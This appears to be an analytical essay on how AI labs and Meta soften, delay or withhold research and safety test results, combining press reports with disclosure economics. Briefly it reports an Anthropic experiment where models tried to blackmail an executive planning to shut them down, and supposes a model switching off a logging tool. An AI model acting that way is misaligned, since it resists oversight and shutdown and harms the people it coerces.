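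In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus". Policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, he said, and most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. The review also affected which projects people took on, since they didn't want to spend months on work they might not be allowed to publish.

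A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a paper takes a researcher four months, and publishing it is worth as much to her as ten months of work. If the chance of approval is q, the paper is worth starting only when 10q is more than 4, so q has to be above 40%. If reviewers become stricter and q falls from 90% to 60%, she still writes it. If q falls to 35%, she picks another subject. The reviewers then have nothing to reject, and the lab can truthfully tell a journalist that it hasn't blocked a single paper on the subject all year. (Some researchers would write the paper anyway, out of conscience or because colleagues could use it, so the real effect is less abrupt.)

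A former OpenAI researcher, who may be the same person, told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Unequal standards can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate, because the lab withholds more of its unfavourable findings, a practice called selective disclosure. If a lab's researchers write 20 papers with favourable findings and 20 with unfavourable ones, and reviewers approve 18 of the favourable papers but only six of the others, outsiders will read 24 papers, three-quarters of them favourable.

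Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from the company's commercial side, though he suspected this would be harder now.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google's review process is the best documented, because journalists read the company's internal web pages and some of its reviewers' messages. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) describes a review that Google added to its usual check for trade secrets, starting in June 2020 according to three employees. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, so the rule could affect what Google studied as well as what it published.

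The list covered dozens of subjects, including analysing faces and emotions, sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, and looking for bias in Google's own services. It also included China, Iran, Israel, COVID-19, religion, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, location data, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Extra scrutiny makes sense for some of these, since a careless paper on guessing people's politics from their faces could do harm. A similar reason is harder to find for insurance. Google's own researchers were also better placed than anyone else to study bias in its services.

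Reuters found three papers in which reviewers had asked for a less negative picture of the company's technology.

The first was about recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version says instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google products, and the final paper, for reasons Reuters couldn't establish, doesn't credit the Google researchers who worked on it.

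Another paper, on understanding foreign languages, originally mentioned mistakes by Google Translate. According to one source, the authors softened this at the reviewers' request. The published version states that they used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations, so an attentive reader can still infer that Google Translate made mistakes.

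In the last case, researchers showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A draft of their paper explained how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers, the paper no longer discussed these legal risks, but Google did publish it.

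Google declined to comment on the report. Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of research, said that month that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Three altered papers are few compared with 200, but journalists could count only the cases that sources told them about.

The dispute over a paper Timnit Gebru co-wrote became public in the same month. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team. The paper argued that AI that imitates human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google told Gebru to retract it or take her name off. She objected and set conditions for staying. Gebru said Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters couldn't determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

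Dean complained that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. Any academic referee might raise the same objection, but would normally ask for another paragraph rather than a retraction. Dean also said that Gebru had submitted the paper too late for a proper review. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, her colleagues replied in a blog post that Google had approved the paper internally and later changed its mind.

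Google promised reforms in early 2021. That February, Reuters reported from a recording of a staff meeting that the company was testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and that most papers would not need extra vetting. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" process had been confusing. A questionnaire makes review more predictable but doesn't limit what a reviewer can ask for.

That report also cited an email in which Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the Harry Potter paper, told colleagues that company lawyers had replaced "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". Google denied that the lawyers had been trying to control the tone and said the researchers had used some legal terms inaccurately. That may explain some of the edits, though "concerns" is not a legal term.

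### Stricter rules at Google DeepMind

Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind in 2023. Two years later the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the combined lab had made it harder to publish research. The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

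The newspaper also reported that Google held back "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months. Google had good commercial reasons for this. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. A six-month delay keeps a new method from competitors while it is most valuable.

If customers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, move to new versions as quickly as Anthropic's customers do, a paper about one of its weaknesses that was embargoed for six months would reach them when many had stopped using the affected version. The report doesn't show how often, if ever, DeepMind applied the embargo to such papers.

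The scientists also described decisions that competition can't explain. Three former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind was reluctant to share work that made Gemini look worse than other models. One said it had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. He said it had also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like a hostile act. Either paper would have made work harder for DeepMind's communications team, which, according to Axios, is responsible for explaining how the lab is innovating and competing.

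A person close to DeepMind disputed part of this account, saying that the lab doesn't block papers about security flaws and gives companies time to fix the flaws before publication. The same person said the new rules were meant to help researchers, who had grown frustrated at spending time on papers that the lab wouldn't approve. Such rules can save researchers time, but they also mean that researchers drop a subject before writing a draft that could be leaked.

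People outside DeepMind disagreed about whether it should publish more. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine the lab releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But a safety advocate, in the forum post *hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, was sad that DeepMind had published Chinchilla, a paper on training language models more efficiently, and wanted the lab to stop such research until alignment was better understood. An embargo on training methods might please the advocate, but a block on unflattering comparisons would help neither of them.

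### OpenAI's economists

At OpenAI, the argument was about research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's economic research team, left in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had left in recent months, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises a WIRED investigation.

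Four people familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible damage to the economy, such as job losses.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's criticism in an internal memo that WIRED obtained. He didn't think the company should avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was releasing AI as well as studying it, people would expect it to take responsibility for the results and build solutions instead of only raising problems.

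Kwon has a point, since a company that forecasts mass unemployment from its own product will immediately be asked what it plans to do about it. But a university economist can measure job losses without knowing how to prevent them. If a lab holds back each finding until it has a solution, it will delay the worst findings longest, because those problems are the hardest to solve.

OpenAI rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist, and that its work covered disruption as well as benefits. A team can take on more subjects and still publish less bad news, so this response doesn't disprove the accusation. But the reporting doesn't identify a finished study that OpenAI suppressed, so the four sources' accounts don't prove it either. At Google, by contrast, journalists could compare drafts with published papers.

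Miles Brundage had made a more measured complaint when he left OpenAI. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and considered some restrictions reasonable in industry, but they had become too much for him.

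Brundage's account is convincing partly because he doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. As a company becomes more famous, more departments have something to lose from a paper, and each wants to read it before publication. When Brundage left OpenAI, about a year before Cunningham resigned, the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team (Fortune, 2024) and moved its economic research group under the new chief economist.

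Even a director of OpenAI could face criticism over a paper. In 2023, Altman objected to one in which Helen Toner had compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic.

### Telling good reasons from image protection

A lab has legitimate reasons to hold back research. A paper can reveal a method that cost millions of dollars to develop, show attackers how to get around a safeguard, or simply be wrong. Communications staff may also reasonably object to an exaggerated claim, particularly if newspapers are likely to exaggerate it further.

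One way to recognise these reasons is to imagine the same paper reporting the opposite result, that Heron never switches off the logging tool. If the draft reveals a secret training method, the lawyers should want to cut that method either way. If 500 sessions are too few to prove that Heron has a fault, they are also too few to rule one out. But if the reviewers would object only to the unfavourable result, they are probably protecting the company's image.

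How much the reviewers remove is also informative. A trade secret justifies cutting the description of the method, but not the failure rate. A dangerous vulnerability justifies delaying publication until engineers have fixed it, so the delay should have an end date.

Google's recommendation paper does badly on this test, because it is hard to imagine a manager telling researchers with a positive draft to take great care to strike a negative tone. The Harry Potter paper is a mixed case. Because computer scientists are not experts in European privacy law, a lawyer would presumably also have deleted a confident statement that the model was legal. But the lawyer would have had no reason to change "benefits" to "considerations".

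DeepMind's decision to block the paper about Gemini's weaknesses also fails, if it happened as the former employee described. The ChatGPT paper is harder to judge, because blocking it meant giving up a chance to embarrass a rival. But the reviewers were reportedly still worried about how the paper would look, so a lab can protect its image by suppressing bad news about another company.

Outsiders can seldom apply the test with confidence, because they have to guess how the reviewers would have treated a different paper. A lab could find out by giving reviewers pairs of invented drafts that differ only in whether the result makes the company look good, and counting the changes they ask for in each.

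### DeepMind and talk of extinction

Communications staff also try to influence which opinions the public associates with the company. In 2022 *AI Magazine* published a paper by Oxford researchers and Marcus Hutter, who worked at DeepMind and was an honorary professor at the Australian National University. They argued that a superintelligent system trained to seek rewards could end up in a fatal contest with humanity. Vice's technology site, Motherboard, ran the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity".

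DeepMind asked Motherboard to remove its name, saying that the paper had listed Hutter's affiliation with the company by mistake and that he had done the work solely in his university role. A co-author asked for a similar correction. Motherboard refused because the headline contained no factual error, Vice reports.

DeepMind had grounds for complaint, because the headline turned "could" into "will" and a company shouldn't get the credit or the blame for work that an employee does elsewhere. But Hutter's own website put DeepMind first, and the company wouldn't say whether it agreed with the paper. Gebru recalled that Google responded with laughter when she asked whether she could publish her paper under a different affiliation. Google and DeepMind were still separate organisations then, so they may have had different rules. Even so, both positions kept the company's name off an alarming paper.

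Vishal Maini, who has worked in communications at DeepMind, has described a former ban there on talking publicly about extinction risk. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the request to Motherboard. If there was such a ban, it didn't last. Lila Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a public statement in 2023 about reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, and was discussing the subject with journalists in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

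Dex Hunter-Torricke, who ran communications at DeepMind, has criticised the profession more broadly. "I only told half the story," he said in a TIME interview. Before joining DeepMind in 2023, he wrote speeches for Mark Zuckerberg and managed crises for Elon Musk at SpaceX. He decided to leave DeepMind in October 2024.

He meant mostly that he had left things out. He said AI executives kept using the same hopeful examples, such as nuclear fusion, new materials and cures for all diseases, and had no plan for job losses or political upheaval. He also said raising concerns about Google's business with the Israeli government was "essentially off the table" inside the company. Google called this false and said employees were welcome to express their views. A DeepMind spokesperson added that the lab had always given a balanced account of AI's risks and benefits.

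Hunter-Torricke's interview is better evidence about the attitudes of communications staff than about any particular decision. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement and refused to discuss specifics, so he doesn't describe anyone changing a paper or hiding a result. He gave the interview to coincide with the launch of his own nonprofit, and was thinking of standing for the British parliament. He also praised Demis Hassabis as a very responsible leader, which suggests he wasn't speaking out of a grudge.

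IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some DeepMind contracts in Britain forbade criticism of Google for life. Those contracts might have made it hard for researchers to speak freely after leaving.

### Whether alarm is a form of marketing

Many critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products rather than understate it, because a product powerful enough to end the world would appeal to investors.

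The charge became widespread in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

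Anthropic was weeks away from a possible stock market listing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing. Fortune (2026) noted that sceptics had long seen such warnings as a way to make products seem all-powerful. President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation as a "scam", according to the Greek news site Dnews' *Ακόμη ένας ερευνητής της ΑΙ προειδοποιεί*.

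AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that talk of future catastrophe made existing harms look small and let AI companies present themselves as the only ones who could control the technology. In March 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were worried about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Executives including Musk then called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. AlgorithmWatch points out that the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played down its catastrophic risks.

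Hunter-Torricke's account supports part of this. He spent months on DeepMind's preparations for the first international AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He told TIME that technology companies had pushed the summit towards speculative and technical risks, and that it ended in a few non-binding agreements. Google replied that the summit had led to important conversations and to safety frameworks it still uses.

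Researchers also choose some experiments partly for the impression they will make. Anthropic once put its models in a fictional company, where they tried to blackmail an executive who was planning to shut them down. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point had been to have something to describe to policymakers, with results that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A test designed to persuade can still be sound, but readers can infer little from its vividness about how often models would do such a thing in normal use. The experiment was also aimed at policymakers, who can restrict Anthropic, rather than at customers.

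Companies did not invent the danger to sell AI, though that is the simplest version of the charge. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that these worries go back decades, well before Anthropic and OpenAI existed. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%, close to Hubinger's.

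Some of the people raising concerns also gave up money. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told the site that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company too. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under but didn't call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

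Wu (2026) reports in *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post* that Bilal Chughtai, who had already left his AI safety job at DeepMind for a nonprofit, issued a similar warning a week after Coxon. Resignations like these make it very unlikely that everyone who calls AI dangerous is trying to sell it, though they can't prove that AI is dangerous.

Hubinger is a harder case because he still worked for Anthropic, though what he wrote makes poor advertising. A company might well want customers to believe that its product is extraordinarily powerful, but it would also want them to believe that it can control that product, and Hubinger said there was no plan for controlling it. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He stressed that he was speaking for himself.

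DeepMind's earlier behaviour is also some evidence against the marketing theory. If talk of extinction reliably attracted investors, DeepMind would have had little reason to ask in 2022 for its name to be removed from the story. But DeepMind already belonged to Google and didn't need to raise money, and ChatGPT hadn't yet made powerful AI fashionable. The same warning could have embarrassed DeepMind then and still helped another company attract investors a few years later.

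A statement can also be sincere and still help the company, and Anthropic can benefit from an employee's post without having written it. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for the general pattern, in which executives warn of catastrophe, present themselves as the responsible developers, and conclude that they must build the technology before somebody worse does. Many of them may believe every step, so their conclusion that the company should carry on needs examining, rather than the sincerity of their warning.

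Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, published within a week of Hubinger's post, is a partial exception because he asked for limits that would apply to Anthropic too. Altman and Musk endorsed it, according to Wu. A slowdown that applied to every company could suit those already ahead, but it would also delay the new models that bring in most of Anthropic's revenue.

Hubinger's post would have been a risky marketing campaign, because few communications departments would choose to give a senator an argument for pausing AI development just before a share sale. Fortune reported that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of the people building AI and said he would introduce legislation to pause its development and ban superintelligence.

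## Why a lab may withhold a test result or never run the test

Reviewers can soften or block a paper only after someone has made a finding. A lab can also withhold the result of a routine safety test, or never run the test. Economists have studied both choices since the early 1980s, mostly by thinking about sellers who know more about a product than their customers. They started from the surprising result that keeping quiet shouldn't work.

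### Why silence should fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes someone selling boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are in it, and he can't lie because buyers will count them later. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller can therefore do no better than tell buyers the exact number.

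The same thing happens when there are many sellers. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their averages, employers will assume that everyone else has about 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing theirs, which lowers the average of the remaining group to 2.45. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain by revealing it.

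If unravelling worked for AI labs, a ban on lying would be enough to make them reveal their test results. If a lab published no result on whether its model Heron could help build a biological weapon, people would assume that it could, so every lab with a better result would publish it.

But in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), unravelling leads to full disclosure only if communication is free and the audience can detect any withholding. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted his apples, but outsiders often don't know whether a lab has run a particular test, so they can't tell whether it is withholding a result.

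### How silence survives

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that has no commercial value to a rival. In Smith's explanation, investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Suppose Heron's true safety is between 0 (very unsafe) and 1 (perfectly safe), with every value equally likely. The lab has a test result with probability p. It can't lie about a result, but it also can't prove that it doesn't have one. It wants the public to think Heron is as safe as possible, so it publishes any result above a threshold t and withholds the rest.

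When the public sees no result, there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − p the lab ran no test, and Heron's safety is ½ on average. With probability p × t the lab got a result below the threshold, and Heron's safety is t/2 on average. The public's best estimate for a silent lab is therefore:

[(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A lab whose result is exactly t does equally well by publishing it or keeping quiet, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives:

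(p/2)t² + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a lab has a result (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of all labs hiding a result | Share of silent labs hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

If Heron scores 0.3 and only half of labs run the test, its lab withholds the result, because the public will assume a score of 0.41 if none is published. If 90% of labs run the test, the lab publishes the result, because the public would otherwise assume a score of only 0.24.

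Persuading more labs to test doesn't necessarily reduce the number hiding a result. When the share of labs with a result (p) rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each of those labs becomes less likely to hide its result, but more labs have one to hide, so the share of all labs hiding a result barely changes.

It helps much more if the public knows which labs ran the test. If Heron's lab publishes a list of its tests before running them, then p is 1 for everything on the list, t falls to 0, and readers can assume the worst about any missing result. Leading medical journals have applied this idea since 2005 by refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. But the list has to be specific, because a lab that says only "We will test for cyber risks" could still run five tests and publish the best one.

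Even a perfect list of the tests a lab has run wouldn't get every result published, because publishing can do harm. In another model that Smith describes, the lab loses an amount c whenever it publishes. If safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lab withholds every result below 2c (0.2 if c is 0.1), even when everyone knows it ran the test. For a biological weapons test, c might be quite large because the details could help an attacker, so silence about such a test isn't proof of the worst result.

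The theory also underestimates how often managers disclose bad news, as Smith notes. They may do so because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, which doesn't fit well with Anthropic's admission that its bioweapon filters were switched off.

However, unravelling depends on an audience that punishes silence, and AI's audience may not. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, but only 75.2% had anything in it specifically about safety. Download counts were essentially unrelated to how thoroughly developers documented their models. The study measured documentation by counting keywords, which is a crude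 method, and people who download free models may care less about safety than a bank buying access to Claude. Still, if users avoided poorly documented models, the download counts should have shown some sign of it.

### When a duty to publish discourages testing

Even if labs were required to publish whatever they find, a lab could still avoid disclosing an unwelcome result by not running the test.

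In the example above with p at 0.5, suppose the lab's reward equals the public's estimate of Heron's safety. If the lab doesn't test, it gets 0.41. If it does, it gets the result or 0.41, whichever is higher, which averages 0.59. The lab would therefore pay up to 0.17 for the test.

Now suppose the law requires the lab to publish every result, and the lab obeys. If it publishes nothing, the public knows it ran no test and assumes 0.5. The average test result is also 0.5, so the lab gains nothing on average by testing and will skip the test if it costs anything.

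In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) consider firms that can change their prices once they know how risky a product is. A test is still worth something to such a firm if it must disclose the result, but always less than if it can keep quiet. Either rule can be better for the public. A duty to disclose gives customers all the information firms have, but firms that are free to keep quiet gather more information and publish the favourable part. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple rule for telling which effect is larger.

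Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, conclude, more paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. They assume that testing costs nothing. Customers then know that any seller could have tested, so silence looks suspicious and unravelling works again. If disclosure is mandatory, a silent seller can claim not to have tested, because law-abiding sellers with bad results would have published them. Many AI tests are expensive because they take computing time and weeks of expert work, but a lab can run an automated set of questions very cheaply. For cheap tests, the main danger is that a duty to disclose would give labs this excuse for silence.

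Not all economists think less testing is bad. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, agrees that letting sellers keep quiet encourages them to investigate, but argues that it encourages them too much. A seller might pay for a survey that serves no useful purpose, hoping for good news to advertise. Shavell therefore favours requiring sellers to disclose what they find.

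His argument has conditions too. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that it assumes the seller has all the bargaining power and that buyer and seller know equally little before any investigation. They consider a woman who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. If she must show buyers any surveyor's report, she may prefer not to hire a surveyor, so that buyers take her house for an ordinary one.

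AI labs are more like this homeowner than like Shavell's seller, because researchers who have used Heron for months have hunches about it that nobody outside the lab shares. If an engineer has seen it switch off a logging tool, the lab has a better reason to investigate logging than outsiders realise, and a duty to publish makes investigating less attractive. Bar-Gill and Porat also show that letting the seller keep quiet can be the better rule when she uses what she learns to make improvements before the sale. A lab that tests Heron privately and repairs a fault it finds has helped its customers, even if they never hear about it.

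Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) find in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* that stricter enforcement of disclosure rules reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information.

A better remedy is to require both the test and publication of its result. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, a duty to disclose would not have this drawback. But they also give examples of how far actual regulation falls short. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

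Regulators would find it harder to choose compulsory tests for AI than for mattresses. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a regulator listing compulsory tests the year before would probably have left out sycophancy too. Required tests work best for dangers people already understand, such as help with weapons, and someone still has to look for the others.

Who designs the test also matters. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz find that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A lab that sets its own danger threshold and announces only that Heron is below it is reporting a pass/fail result, so readers can't tell whether Heron passed easily or narrowly.

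Strict liability would also encourage testing. It makes a company pay for the damage its product causes, however careful the company was, so in Polinsky and Shavell's model the company wants to know the risk whether or not it has to publish what it learns. This would work for harms such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but much less well for a catastrophe that cost more than the lab could pay.

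### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish such information, and had repeated the promise under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

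| Date in 2025 | What Google did or said |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental" |
| 2 April | Told Fortune it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Explained that there was no report yet because the release was experimental |
| 16 April | Published a short model card |
| 28 April | Added a 17-page document with specific test results, mentioning unnamed outside testers |
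| 29 August | Told TIME that the testers included the UK's AI Security Institute |

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the company released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish a model card at the full launch. But TIME points out that Google had already given the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

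In early April, outsiders knew that Google had test results and wasn't showing them. Under Grossman's assumptions, they would have assumed the worst and Google would have published within hours. Instead, Google took 22 days to publish the report and another 12 to publish its most informative part. Transformer complained that readers couldn't tell whether Google's model made biological weapons easier to build, when OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that their own models were close to doing so.

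In its own document of 28 April, Google reported "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking but judged that they weren't yet dangerous. Google therefore probably wasn't hiding an alarming result. The dates fit just as well with a more ordinary explanation, that the benchmark scores had to be ready on launch day and the safety report didn't. No public document shows who decided to publish the safety report later, or why. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on AI companies to be first and best had grown, which is plausible but isn't evidence about this launch.

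In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, which called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. A spokesperson said that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, only after the release. The spokesperson's statement could easily lead a reader to conclude that the government had tested the model before the public got it. Grossman's buyers would not have drawn that conclusion,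 because they assume the least flattering thing that a statement allows.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* quotes two promises, and the case against Google is stronger on the second. In the first, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it did assess the risks before deployment, and "as appropriate" gives it a lot of discretion, so PauseAI accuses it of violating only the spirit of this promise. In the second, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders were involved. Google didn't answer Fortune's direct question about this in April, and it took five months to answer TIME. PauseAI has the stronger case here, although the commitments contain an exception for sensitive commercial information and set no deadline.

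The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the testers and give the exact dates of testing. Outsiders would then know from the names and dates which results exist, as they do from the list of tests in Dye's model, and could draw conclusions if one were missing.

Other labs had similar gaps. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, its research agent. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. xAI had published nothing on Grok 4 by late August, more than a month after releasing it. "Experimental" and "not frontier" may both be accurate, but a company that applies these labels itself can decide when its promises apply.

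### The legal risk of a written finding

A lab's lawyers have their own reason to worry about research: if a product harms someone, a study in the company's files can prove that the company knew about the danger. Polinsky and Shavell cite plaintiffs who have argued this against makers of drugs, medical devices, cars and cigarettes.

Suppose Heron has a fault that, unless repaired, will lead to a $100 million lawsuit. If the lab never studied the fault, it has a 20% chance of losing, so the expected cost is $20 million. If it studied the fault but didn't repair it, the chance rises to 60% and the expected cost to $60 million. A repair would cost $15 million and prevent both the injuries and the lawsuit.

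A lab that will repair any fault it finds should want the study, because it would pay $15 million instead of $20 million. A lab that won't repair the fault, perhaps because it is also what makes Heron popular, saves $40 million by never commissioning the study. These figures are invented, and a court can also penalise a company for failing to look. Legal risk therefore discourages research most when a company least wants to change its product.

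### Meta's research on its own products

The best-documented case of a technology company limiting research into its own products comes from social media. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked internal studies that included evidence that Instagram worsened how some teenage girls felt about their bodies. The company, which renamed itself Meta that autumn, received bad press because of research it had done itself.

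In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on the company's virtual reality products. They alleged that Meta had changed its rules for studying sensitive subjects, including children, within weeks of Haugen's leak. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that the confidentiality of legal advice would protect their work, or describe their findings more vaguely.

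Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his superiors had the recording deleted.

Meta rejected the accusations, saying they combined a few examples to support a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, some of them about young people's safety. It also pointed out that privacy rules require companies to delete data they collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

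The privacy rules could explain why Meta deleted a recording, though a researcher can usually write down what a family reported without identifying anyone. The 180 studies show that Meta had not banned research on the subject, but not which questions researchers dropped or what the lawyers took out. A company that discouraged only the most worrying studies could still approve many others.

The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to young users. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that the District could use messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's legal exposure. Meta had argued that the messages were confidential, but Williams held that confidentiality doesn't cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed with the ruling, saying that the discussions were routine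 and that nobody had deleted any research findings.

The ruling is stronger evidence than the testimony because a judge read what the lawyers wrote at the time. But Williams ruled on which documents the other side may use, not on whether Meta had defrauded anyone.

The closest example of a company abandoning a study because of its result is Meta's "Project Mercury", which Reuters described in November 2025 from a court filing by school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. According to the filing, Meta then cancelled further work and internally blamed the result on negative media coverage of the company. The filing also quotes employees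 who thought the result was valid, including one who compared keeping quiet about it to what tobacco companies did.

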